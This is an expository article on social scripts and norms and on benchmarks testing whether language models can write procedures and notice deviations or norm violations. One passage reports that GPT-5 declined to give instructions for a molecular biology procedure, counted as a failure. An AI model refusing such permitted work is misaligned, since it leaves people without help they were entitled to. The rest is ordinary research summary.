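# Do language models know social scripts well enough to notice norm violations?

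## Scripts, norms and what noticing a violation requires

A social script is people's shared knowledge of who takes part in a familiar occasion, what they do, in what order and why. The standard example is a restaurant meal, and others include a visit to the doctor, a lecture and a trip to the grocery store. Psychologists call any organised knowledge about a kind of event an "event schema", and a script is an event schema whose parts have an order. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a situation, and those who break it may face disapproval or punishment from others.

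Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Much of that text concerns restaurants, doctors and shops, so the models should be able to recite what usually happens in them. Noticing that a guest has just behaved badly is a different ability, and later sections describe experiments that try to measure it. The concepts behind those experiments are older than language models and come from artificial intelligence research in the 1970s, and from memory research, philosophy and sociology.

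### The restaurant script

Writers leave out most of what happens in a story, which makes stories hard for computers to understand. Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, thought that readers fill the gaps with routines they already know. Their paper *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) introduced the script to account for knowledge of everyday situations and the plan to account for general knowledge about new ones. It also described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. Their 1977 book contained the restaurant script that later writers borrowed. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) adapted it roughly as follows.

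| Part of the script | In the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, exiting |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more |

Each scene consists of smaller actions. The ordering scene has nine, from picking up the menu to the cook preparing the food. Their sequence is mostly more than habit, because one action usually makes the next possible. The cook, for example, cannot prepare a dish that nobody has chosen. Roles and props are slots with limits on what can fill them, and each has a typical filler that applies when the story gives none. A server must be a living person, may be a man or a woman, and does not normally wear a suit of armour.

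In a three-sentence story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Any reader can report that he ate the lasagna, spoke to a waiter or waitress and got a bill, though none of this is in the text. The first sentence brings the whole restaurant script to mind. John fills the customer slot, lasagna fills the food slot, and the reader infers the rest from the script. If John turns up later with tomato stains on his shirt, the reader knows they came from the lasagna. Ordinary grammar also relies on the script, because once John has entered the restaurant, a writer can mention "the waitress" without having introduced one.

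Scripts also come in variants, which Schank and Abelson called tracks. At a fast-food counter, customers pay before eating and can leave as soon as they finish. In a restaurant with table service, where the bill usually comes after the meal, a customer who did the same would be leaving without paying. An observer must therefore know which track a customer is on to judge whether they have done something wrong.

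### Evidence that people use scripts

Script theory began as a proposal about computer programs, and it was an open question whether people have scripts in their heads too. Bower and colleagues ran seven experiments to find out. In the first, 161 Stanford students each listed about 20 things that people generally do on one of five occasions. An earlier instruction, to write a boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, had failed because the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. The lists agreed surprisingly well. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, of which only four were mentioned by only one student. The six actions mentioned most often were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying the bill and leaving.

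The researchers then asked 30 students to mark where the natural parts of ten such stories ended. The students again agreed with one another, and most stories divided into a few scenes. Bower and colleagues concluded that a script is more a tree of goals and subgoals than a chain of actions. You can answer a "why" question by moving one level up the tree. For example, a diner speaks to the waiter because he is ordering, and he is ordering because he wants to eat.

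Errors in recall gave evidence that people use scripts while reading. In the third experiment, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines, each mentioning only some of the actions in its script. After a 20-minute task, they wrote down what they remembered. When they had read one story from a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were script actions that the story had never mentioned. This rose to 31% when they had read two stories from the same script, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist, and was 28% when they had read three.

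A recognition test with 45 other students gave clearer results. They rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). When students had read one story from a script, sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, script actions the stories had not mentioned averaged 3.91, and false sentences from outside the script averaged 1.71. After three stories from the same script, the unmentioned actions averaged 4.81, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so on average students leaned towards thinking they had read them.

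Bower and colleagues explained this with two memory traces. Reading leaves a record of the actual sentences and also activates the matching actions in the general script. Once the record of the sentences fades, the reader relies on the activity in the script, which doesn't show whether a sentence or mere association produced it. A second story from the same script adds to the activity of the same actions, so the errors increase. The paper calls this model "regrettably complex", but other studies support the finding it explains. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*, a later study, lists several in which people falsely recalled or recognised typical actions, and Abbott, Black and Smith (1985), in *The Representation of Scripts in Memory*, treated it as known that readers use scripts to fill gaps and predict what comes next.

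The students filled in the missing actions without being asked, so script knowledge works without an instruction, which should help readers notice violations. But a reader who supplies missing steps automatically may also supply a step that the character really did skip. If a story ends with the guest going home and never mentions the bill, most readers will assume the guest paid. Script knowledge also distorts memory for order. In the fifth experiment, students studied lists of script actions, a few of them far out of place, and then tried to rebuild the order they had seen. On average, they put the misplaced actions about 48% of the way back toward their usual positions in the script.

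By contrast, people recalled departures that get in the way of the goal better than routine actions. In the last experiment, the researchers inserted three kinds of interruption into script stories. In an obstacle, something needed for the next action is missing, as when the customer cannot read a French menu. In an error, an action has the wrong result, as when the customer orders a hamburger and gets a hot dog. A distraction, such as soup spilled on the customer, sets up a new goal and temporarily takes the customer out of the script. The 24 students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of irrelevant details such as the print on the menu. The difference between interruptions and ordinary actions was reliable, but the difference between ordinary actions and irrelevant details may not carry over to other stories. So people do notice departures from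 routine, at least when they affect what the character is trying to do.

This evidence comes largely from American undergraduates in the 1970s, and the lists they wrote leave out some norms. Bower and colleagues point out that people don't mention what they take for granted. Traditional Japanese diners, for example, rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a restaurant. The students' lists contain nothing about how close the waiter stands or when someone may sit down at a stranger's table. A person can recite the script perfectly and still omit the conventions that would be most embarrassing to break.

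### What usually happens and what ought to happen

The "script norms" that Bower and colleagues list are norms in the statistical sense, recording how often people mention each action. That frequency is a poor guide to whether an action is obligatory. Looking at the menu was among the actions mentioned most often and leaving a tip was not, but an American diner who leaves no tip will very likely offend someone, while a regular who orders without opening the menu will not.

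In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* restates, people prefer to conform to a social norm if they believe that others will conform (an empirical expectation) and that others think they ought to conform (a normative expectation). Carrying an umbrella in the rain depends on neither expectation, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did or thought. Diners, by contrast, tip because they expect other diners to tip and believe that waiters and companions think they should, and many would stop if they came to believe otherwise.

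Bicchieri also explains why such expectations are needed. Social norms apply to situations in which each person is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does better if nobody does. A diner would gain by walking out before the bill arrives, but if all diners did so there would be no restaurants. This conflict is not visible in the script. Most of the script's actions make the next one possible, but a diner can leave without paying. Paying is tied to leaving by other people's expectation that diners will pay first, and by the law.

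People who believe in a norm do not always follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* stresses that people's actions match what they think is right only when they have both a conditional preference for conforming and the belief that others will conform. A passenger may sincerely believe that everyone should buy a ticket and still ride free on a line where nobody buys one. So one cannot infer a norm just by counting behaviour, whether on a street corner or in a large body of text.

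Scripts are important in Bicchieri's account because they are how a norm comes to apply. People recognise a situation as a familiar kind and recall its script, which brings to mind what others expect of them. They rarely work out those expectations from first principles. For example, a guest is wrong not to offer to pay at a restaurant, but would give offence by asking for the bill at a friend's dinner table.

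The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed in the 1960s how strongly people react when such expectations fail. In his breaching experiments, students deliberately upset ordinary routines, for instance by haggling over a fixed price in a chain store. In the best-known case, described in Harvey's *Researching the Real World* (2012), Garfinkel asked students to spend between 15 minutes and an hour at home behaving like boarders, which meant being polite and impersonal, using formal address, and speaking only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students refused or failed. The other students' families reacted with bewilderment, embarrassment or anger, and asked what was the matter or whether the student was ill. One student, who had been helping himself to snacks from the refrigerator for years, made his mother furious by asking in front of her friends whether she would mind if he took one.

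The students did nothing that would break a list of good manners, but their politeness was wrong for a family at home. Their families noticed at once, without being told to watch for anything. They guessed at overwork, illness or a quarrel with a fiancée, as though the right explanation would make the behaviour normal again. When the students explained themselves, order returned, though not always good humour. "We're not rats, you know," one sister said. The lesson, according to *Ethnomethodology*, an encyclopedia article on Garfinkel's field, is that people trust one another to keep to shared ways of making sense of things, and treat a failure to do so as a moral matter.

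Harvey cautions that these were not experiments in the classic sense, since they had no controls and Garfinkel was not trying to prove a cause. They show that breaches can bring protest, but not how often people notice them. Some of the families thought the breaches were a joke. People also often notice a breach but say nothing, out of tact, when someone loses their composure or is obviously confused, so silence is weak evidence that a person has noticed nothing.

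### Four guests in a restaurant

Suppose that four guests each depart from the restaurant script.

The first diner reads the menu twice before ordering. In the script, diners read it once, so the second reading is a deviation (any departure from the usual course), though nobody minds it.

The second guest orders soup and learns that the kitchen has run out. This is an obstacle in Schank and Abelson's sense. The guest must choose another dish, but no one has done anything wrong.

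The third eats a full meal and walks out without paying. This deviation is a norm violation because other people would object and would expect everyone else to object too.

The fourth guest, like the third, eats a full meal and leaves without paying, but does so because the fire alarm has gone off. Both guests break the restaurant script in the same way and leave the owner short of money, so the difference between them lies outside that script. CogSci Summaries, a digest of cognitive science research, reports that Schank and Abelson's 1977 book allows one script to call up another while the first is on hold, and a fire alarm seems a fair example. Nobody thinks a guest should queue at the till while the alarm is ringing, though many people would expect the guest to come back and pay afterwards.

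The restaurant script alone can separate an ordinary meal from all four of these. It cannot sort the four from one another. That takes further abilities, and later experiments test them more or less one at a time:

1. *Producing the script.* A person or a program can list what happens in a restaurant, in a sensible order.
2. *Registering a deviation.* It reacts differently when an event departs from that course, whether or not anyone would mind.
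3. *Judging a violation.* Asked about the four guests, it condemns the third and lets the other three go.
4. *Noticing unprompted.* It picks out the third guest when nobody has asked whether anything was amiss, as Garfinkel's families did.
5. *Seeing the purpose.* It knows what the routine is for, and so can deal with cases in which the usual step and the point of the step come apart.

A customer can skip a step of the script and still keep to its purpose, for example by leaving a phone number when the machine rejects his card and returning with cash the next morning. A customer who knowingly pays with a forged banknote carries out every step but defeats the purpose. The goal tree is only partly helpful here. Moving one level up explains why the customer orders, because ordering serves his own goal of eating, but that goal doesn't explain why he pays, because paying serves the owner.

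Success at one ability also does not guarantee success at another. Bower and colleagues mention the uneducated guest at a state dinner who gets through the meal by copying the neighbours, and so behaves correctly with hardly any script to recite. The gap between judging and noticing is the easiest to overlook, because the question "Did anyone here do something wrong?" already directs attention to conduct and hints that there may be something to find.

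### Counting errors and reading a model's expectations

A reader looking for violations can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to flag a real violation, and a false alarm is a flag on something that isn't one. (Bower and colleagues use "false alarm" in the older sense from memory research, where a reader claims to recognise a sentence that was never in the story.) Suppose we have 100 restaurant stories. In 20 of them a guest breaks a norm, 40 contain a harmless, unlucky or excused deviation, and 40 are entirely routine. Three imaginary readers might score as follows.

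| Reader | Misses (of 20 violations) | False alarms (of 80 other stories) | Stories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Flags every deviation | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Weighs each deviation | 4 | 8 | 88% |

The reader who flags nothing is right 80% of the time despite having no ability to notice violations. The one who flags every deviation never misses a violation, but two out of three of its flags are wrong. Neither problem can be seen from a single percentage of correct answers, so a fair test reports missed violations and false flags separately.

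With a language model, researchers can also look past the answers. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the preceding text)

If the model gives "bill" a probability of one half after "the guest asked for the", the surprisal is 1 bit. If it gives "trombone" a probability of one in a million, the surprisal is about 20 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. People show a similar but faint effect when they read. In the sixth experiment by Bower and colleagues, readers took 2.60 seconds to read a sentence when the text had just mentioned the action immediately before it in the script, and 2.73 seconds when the last action mentioned was two steps back. At three steps the time was 2.68 seconds, so the effect did not grow with distance.

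High surprisal means that a word was unexpected, which is evidence for the second ability but not yet for the third. The trombone is very surprising, but it doesn't wrong anyone. "He slipped out without paying" describes a wrong, but in words so familiar that a model may predict them quite easily.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect some property of the text, such as whether the guest has paid. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers. Probing requires either an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

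Whichever measure they choose, researchers use minimal pairs to find out what causes a change in it. A minimal pair is two test items that differ in one relevant detail. For example, a guest leaves without paying in two stories, after a fire alarm rings in the first and after the guest's phone rings in the second. If a model flags a violation only in the second story, the fire alarm must have made the difference. A model that flags both stories is wrong about the first, and one that flags neither has missed the violation in the second. A strict test gives credit only when both answers are right.

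## Writing out and repairing everyday procedures

The simplest test of script knowledge is to ask a model to list the steps of a familiar activity. Five years ago, language models often failed this test. They now usually pass it for short practical tasks, and researchers have moved on to harder variants, such as finding a wrong step in someone else's list.

### Baking a cake with GPT-2

In *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021), Sancheti and Rudinger tested three models with 16 wordings of a request for the steps in an everyday procedure. BART and T5 returned only the request itself or filler symbols. GPT-2, released in 2019, produced steps for baking a cake, but they were impossible to follow. One list began with cooling and serving a baked cake, then put it in a pan and into the oven, and never included mixing the batter. The lists improved when the researchers supplied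 the first two steps, though one of these called for adding flour and mixing by hand five times within six steps.

Ordinary text contains few complete scripts because it leaves out what everyone knows. DeScript, a dataset from 2016, addresses this by asking crowd workers to write them. It has 100 descriptions of each of 40 scenarios, such as flying in an airplane and washing dishes. One description of baking a cake has eleven steps, from gathering the ingredients to refrigerating the leftovers, and includes turning off the oven.

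Sancheti and Rudinger fine-tuned GPT-2, training it a little further on a small set of these descriptions, and tested it on scenarios they had held back. They then repaired its lists in three steps. A classifier removed actions that seemed to belong to another scenario, such as tipping a waiter while baking a cake. A second program deleted exact repetitions but not paraphrases, because the available paraphrase detector had labeled "open a faucet" and "close a faucet" as the same action. Finally, another classifier predicted which action in each pair came first, and a sorting program used those predictions to reorder the list.

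The main measure was BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human-written versions. GPT-2 scored 3 to 6 before fine-tuning, depending on the wording of the prompt. It scored 31 to 32 after fine-tuning and 33 to 35 after the repairs. A copy of GPT-2 that started from random parameters and was trained only on the DeScript examples scored 14 to 19. So GPT-2 had learned a good deal about these occasions from general text, but prompting alone did not elicit that knowledge.

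BLEU is a crude measure, and in this study it had no significant correlation with the researchers' own ratings of the lists, which are more informative. With the prompt wording that had the best BLEU score, the repairs raised the share of relevant steps from 73% to 83%, and the share of neighbouring steps in the right order from 74% to 88%. The rating for missing steps stayed at 2.5, on a scale from 1 (almost nothing missing) to 4 (severe gaps), because a filter can delete and rearrange steps but cannot add them. In the worst case, GPT-2 wrote eight steps for taking the underground that included getting into a car and ended with watching a movie, and the repairs cut them down to "walk into the designated area".

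### What belongs, what comes first, and what precedes what

A model may write a bad list of steps because it does not know the procedure or because it is poor at writing lists. *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested script knowledge without requiring the model to write lists. It used BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, and divided script knowledge into three questions.

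1. *Which steps belong?* BERT saw an occasion and a candidate step, such as "clean laundry" and "gather dirty clothes", with a blank between them. The researchers compared the probabilities of "include" and "except" in the blank.
2. *Which step comes first?* The model scored phrases of the form "taking bus start with finding bus stop", and the highest score won.
3. *Which of two steps precedes the other?* Here the blank stood between two steps, for instance putting clothes in the dryer and turning it on, and the choice was between "before" and "after".

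The test covered 60 occasions. The first question asked BERT to pick the steps of one occasion from a pool containing the steps of all 60. Without fine-tuning, it found 7% of the right steps, and fewer than 1% of its picks were correct. It chose the right first step for 11 of the 60 occasions and scored 64 out of 100 on order. Fine-tuning did not improve the order score. It helped most with the first question, where BERT found about a third of the right steps and 45% of its picks were correct.

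Jin and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned the usual order of events but hardly anything about which events belong to an occasion. Both conclusions need some caution. BERT's original training never required it to choose between "include" and "except", so the form of the question may partly explain its failure, as the researchers suggest. The order score gives credit for the longest series of words or steps that appears in the same order in the model's list and the reference. Even a random order earns some credit, because shuffling ten steps leaves about four of them, on average, in the right relative order. A score of 64 is better than that, but it doesn't mean that BERT could put a whole script in order.

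### Whole procedures in 2026

Models have since become fluent enough to write a well-formed list of steps, so the question now is whether the steps would work. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How2Everything*. They collected 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 for the test, divided equally among 14 topics such as food, health, law and transportation. A model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and must write the procedure. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) then compares it with the original and checks for a *critical failure*, which is an omission, a harmful addition, a contradiction or vagueness bad enough to keep someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. Harmless differences from the original do not count.

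GPT-5 produced procedures without a critical failure in 68% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, reached 46%, and the smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, reached about 6%. Longer procedures were harder for every model that the researchers analysed in detail. For GPT-5, each additional step lowered the odds of a faultless procedure by about 15%. Typical faults were missing actions, missing quantities or temperatures, and contradictory steps. Refusals also counted as failures, as when GPT-5 declined to give instructions for a molecular biology procedure.

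These percentages depend on the judge. The standard judge, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples. Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues on 85% to 88%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, one Qwen model's score fell from 39% to 20%, but the leading models ranked in the same order under every judge. Longer answers also tended to score higher, even after the researchers limited the length of each step.

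Human annotators also found it hard to tell a harmless deviation from a serious one, even in a recipe. In the pilot rounds, many either flagged every difference from the original or overlooked obvious failures in smoothly written text. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training materials and a qualifying test raised it to 0.59. Even then, agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.31.

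To test whether the models had simply memorised web pages, Chang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the source pages up to ten extra times. Its perplexity on those pages, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word, fell from 10.4 to 1.4, so it could almost recite them. But its score on procedures from the same pages rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%. Evidently, a model can come this close to memorising a text and still be unable to produce a sound procedure from it.

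### Taking a procedure apart

A single verdict on a finished plan does not show which part of the knowledge is weak. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, tested the parts separately, using 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. The procedures are short, with a median of four steps. Each one serves for five tasks:

- *Last-step selection.* The model picks the final step from four candidates.
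- *Missing-step recovery.* It does the same for a gap anywhere in the list.
- *Incorrect-step detection.* It finds the one step that the researchers have replaced with a step from another procedure.
- *Reordering.* It puts shuffled steps back in their original order.
- *Next-step generation.* It reads the beginning of a procedure and writes the next step.

The models also wrote complete plans from the goal alone. For these plans and for next-step generation, the score is the share of answers in which a model judge found no critical failure, a criterion from Chang and colleagues. The other scores are the share of exactly correct answers. The evaluation covered twelve models, two of them in two settings. The table gives the percentages for five of the twelve.

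| Model | Last step | Missing step | Incorrect step | Order | Next step | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.7 | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
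| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | – | – | – | – |

The wikiHow tasks are much easier than the earlier benchmark. Qwen3 32B scored 74% on the wikiHow tasks and 46% on the earlier benchmark, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% on the first and GPT-5's 68% on the second should not be read as progress. The wikiHow results do support the claim that a strong model of 2026 can write out a short everyday procedure, which GPT-2 could not.

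Ordering steps looked like BERT's strength in 2022, but it is now the hardest of the five tasks for the strongest models. Most of this reversal comes from the scoring. Rahmani and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the whole sequence matches the published one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from 87% for two steps to 33% for nine or more. A measure that gives partial credit falls only from 87 to 77 over the same range. Some of the orders marked wrong must be acceptable, since it often doesn't matter which of two ingredients goes into the bowl first.

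Scores on the five tasks predict fairly well which models write good plans. Across the 14 configurations, the rank correlation with full-plan scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, is 0.96 for reordering, 0.93 for incorrect-step detection and 0.85 for missing-step recovery, the lowest of the five. But the models range from very small to very large, and almost any two tests of competence would rank such a varied group similarly. Some individual models don't fit the pattern. Two versions of Qwen3 4B both found about 50% of the incorrect steps, but one wrote valid plans 57% of the time and the other 11%. Qwen3 32B wrote valid plans for nearly three quarters of the goals, but did little better than guessing when it had to pick a missing step. Because the correlations compare models rather than single procedures, they also don't imply that a model that finds the error in a cake recipe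 can write that recipe.

Neither benchmark has a human score for any of these tasks. People checked only the materials and the judges. In the wikiHow benchmark, they approved 81.5% of a sample of 200 procedures, so a fair number in the answer key are doubtful. Nobody therefore knows whether an attentive person would score higher than 71% on incorrect steps.

### Finding the step that does not belong

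Of the five tasks, incorrect-step detection comes closest to testing whether a model notices a deviation. The researchers replace one randomly chosen step with a step from another procedure in the same category, which a program selects for its similarity in meaning. A recipe gets a step from another recipe rather than one about repairing a car, so a model cannot identify the wrong step by topic alone. The procedures have a median of four steps, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 71% of the time, and the weakest 48%.

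The added context in longer procedures helped the stronger model but not the weaker one. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 68.5% on four-step procedures to 80% on those with nine or more steps, while Qwen3 4B fell from 51% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight. Both did worse when the foreign step came first than when it came last, and the gap was large for Qwen3 4B (27% against 60%). Memorised articles probably don't explain the models' success at detection. On 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, detection scores averaged only 0.6 points lower after adjusting for category and length, whereas full-plan scores dropped by 16 points.

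Results also varied by subject. Averaged over all configurations, models found 72% of the foreign steps in the food and entertaining category, but only about 55% in the two categories for education and communication. Yet they wrote valid plans more often for education and communication than for food. One possible reason is that cooking steps depend tightly on one another, whereas advice about communicating can often include a stray step and still make sense. This is only a guess, because Rahmani and colleagues warn that length and familiarity also differ between categories. If it is right, foreign steps should be harder to find in procedures for social occasions than in most others.

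The task also differs from noticing an error unprompted. The instructions tell the model that there is an incorrect step and that it must choose exactly one. The model cannot answer that every step is correct, so the test neither measures false alarms nor penalizes a model that would flag an error in any list.

A step from another procedure should also be easier to spot than a socially wrong one. The steps for a dinner guest might be to accept the invitation, buy a bottle of wine, give it to the host, eat, say thank you and leave. If "preheat the oven" replaces the third step, the new step does nothing for a guest, and the wine never reaches the host. A reader can find the fault by asking whether each step helps with the goal and follows from the step before. Suppose instead that the list is complete, but the guest takes the unopened bottle back home on the way out. This step involves the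 same people and objects as the rest of the evening, comes at a sensible moment and even leaves the guest better off. It is wrong because the host would mind, which a check of goals and preconditions will not reveal.

Some social wrongs, such as a step that tells the guest to steal the silver, are probably easier to notice than a stray line from a recipe, because their wording is enough to identify them. It is harder to notice when an ordinary action is wrong because of who does it, when, or to whom.

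### One cook, several guests

*ScEdit* (2025), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, explains that researchers distinguish two kinds of script. Narrative scripts describe a sequence of events as a story would, and goal-oriented scripts list the steps toward a goal. Both 2026 benchmarks use goal-oriented scripts. Their procedures usually address one person, "you", who has one aim, and other people appear mainly as suppliers or recipients. In a restaurant, by contrast, people have different aims and have obligations to one another.

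In the older work, Sancheti and Rudinger's repaired GPT-2 confused attending a wedding with getting married. In one list, the same person schedules the reception, invites the friends, hands a wedding present to the guests and takes an invitation. Over five such lists, raters found 28% of the steps irrelevant but judged every pair of relevant neighbouring steps to be in the right order, so a list can get a perfect score for order even when it mixes up host and guest. Large models are unlikely to make this particular mistake today, but the newer benchmarks don't score roles separately either.

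The procedures in these studies are mostly practical. The largest wikiHow categories in the benchmark of Rahmani and colleagues are Android phones, computers and garden pests, and none of the 14 topics of Chang and colleagues is social life. Rahmani and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 delete every step that was not strictly required for the task, which could easily have removed courtesies, since a guest can finish dinner without thanking anybody. The judges, too, look for failures to reach the goal. Chang and colleagues give the example of a terracotta pot made as a gift, where changing the gift message from the original does not count as a critical failure. That is sensible for a craft tutorial, but at a party the message might be what gives offence.

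The procedures in *How2Everything* occasionally include obligations to other people. In one, a seller who wants to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment must notify the co-owners and wait 30 days in case one of them wants to buy it before selling to an outsider. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both kept the waiting period. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the seller send the letters, keep the receipts and go straight on to the sale, which gave the co-owners notice but no time to act on it. The judge caught the omission, but the original procedure listed the 30-day wait as a step and the goal mentioned a "required legal procedure", and informal situations such as dinner invitations rarely provide either cue.

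## Stories in which a needed step is cancelled or left out

The wikiHow test told the models that one of the steps was wrong. Readers of a story get no such hint, but they usually slow down when a character does something that an earlier event has ruled out. In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and language models react to such contradictions without being asked to look for errors. They timed people as they read and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the same words.

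Their experiment is also relevant to norm violations, because readers can assume that a guest paid if the story merely leaves out the bill, but not if it says that he slipped out before the bill came. A system that treats both stories the same way will either wrongly report a violation in the first or miss the one in the second.

### Three versions of a cake

The researchers wrote 21 English stories about everyday activities, of roughly 150 to 160 words each, using the DeScript descriptions as a basis. Every story names its activity at the start, which should bring the script to mind, and contains a later step that depends on an earlier one. In the cake story, Anne bakes for a party and adds star-shaped sprinkles, for which she first needs cake decorations. The earlier step has three versions:

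- *Stated.* Anne gets the decorations.
- *Negated.* There are no decorations to be had.
- *Omitted.* The story says nothing about getting decorations.

The later step follows in all three, separated from the earlier step by about 74 words on other parts of the activity, so a reader has to remember the missing decorations for several sentences. The researchers also avoided using the same words in both steps, so a model cannot detect the conflict by matching words and must use the fact that sprinkles are a kind of decoration.

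### What slowed the readers

The readers were 251 native English speakers. Each read three stories on different topics, one in each version. They read one paragraph at a time at their own speed, and the researchers measured the reading time per character for the paragraph with the later step. The researchers dropped a story about bowling because of a typo, which left 704 readings.

People read more slowly when the story had cancelled the earlier step. They took about 23% more time per character than in the stated version (a coefficient of 0.21 on the logarithm of reading time, standard error 0.04) and about 19% more than in the omitted version (0.17, standard error 0.05). The omitted version took about 4% longer than the stated version, but the difference was not reliable (0.04, standard error 0.05). Hong and colleagues conclude that readers easily supply the missing step from their script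 knowledge, as the false memories in the experiments of Bower and colleagues would suggest. But the 4% estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a slowdown of up to about 15%.

After each story, the readers also rated how sure they were that each step had happened, from 0 (not sure at all) to 7 (very sure). For the earlier step, the average was 6.41 when the story stated it, 4.85 when the story omitted it and 3.67 when the story negated it. The ratings for the later step were similar (6.13, 4.91 and 3.79), although every version says it took place. The researchers suggest that some readers of the negated version decided that Anne could not have added the sprinkles, while others assumed that she had found decorations after all.

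The researchers had not expected the lower ratings after an omission. Their explanation is that a step that fits easily into the script attracts little attention and leaves a weaker memory. People treated the omitted step much like the stated one while reading, but rated it about halfway between stated and negated when asked about it. It is not obvious which of these two patterns a model should match.

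### What the models registered

Hong and colleagues report results for 24 models, the newest of which were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. They gave each model the story up to the later step, recorded the probability of every word or word fragment in that step, and converted the probabilities to surprisal. They could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide those models' probabilities. Five of the models were fill-in-the-blank models, which also received the text after the step.

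GPT-3's surprisal for the words "added star-shaped sprinkles" was 20.31 when Anne had fetched the decorations, 27.94 when the story left this out, and 27.98 when there were no decorations. The paper labels these figures averages, but they look like totals for the whole phrase. GPT-3 gave every fragment after "star" a probability of at least 0.95, so those fragments add almost no surprisal, and an average above 20 would require an implausibly small probability for "star".

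If the logarithms are base 2, the phrase was about 200 times as probable in the version where Anne had fetched the decorations as in either of the other two. Its probability was nearly the same in those two, although only one of them makes the sprinkles impossible.

Seven of the 24 models registered the contradiction across the whole set of stories, meaning their surprisal was reliably higher in the negated version than in the stated one. None of the seven was a blank-filling model or had fewer than two billion parameters. The table compares them with the human readers. The model figures are differences in log surprisal and the human figures are differences in log reading time, so their sizes are not directly comparable. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

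| | Negated minus stated | Omitted minus stated | Negated minus omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.21* | 0.04 | 0.17* |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.59* | 0.52* | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.51* | 0.57* | −0.06 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-instruct-beta) | 0.21* | 0.39* | −0.17 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.21* | 0.36* | −0.15 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.22* | 0.37* | −0.15 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28* | 0.36* | −0.07 |
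| GPT-3 (curie) | 0.23* | 0.46* | −0.23* |

For people, results when the story left out the needed step were close to those when it stated the step. For every model, they were closer to those when the story negated the step, or the later step was even more surprising. In curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, the later step was reliably more surprising when the needed step was left out than when it was negated. Only text-davinci-003 had the same order as people, with the later step most surprising after a negation, but the difference of 0.08 could easily be chance.

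### Shorter stories and a larger set

A model might miss the contradiction because the earlier step is too far back in the text. To test this, Hong and colleagues removed all the sentences between the two steps. The models that had failed before still failed, and, surprisingly, most of those that had succeeded now failed too. The coefficient for text-davinci-003 fell from 0.59 to 0.20 and was no longer reliable. Only davinci and curie, of the seven models, still detected the contradiction.

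It would be odd if a model could connect the two steps across 74 words but not when they are side by side. The researchers suspect that the cuts broke the chain of events, and they did not check that the shortened stories still made sense. If Anne fetches the decorations and adds them without having baked anything, the sprinkles are unexpected even in the stated version, which narrows the gap between versions. So the short versions make it unlikely that distance alone caused the weaker models to fail, but they provide little evidence about the stronger ones.

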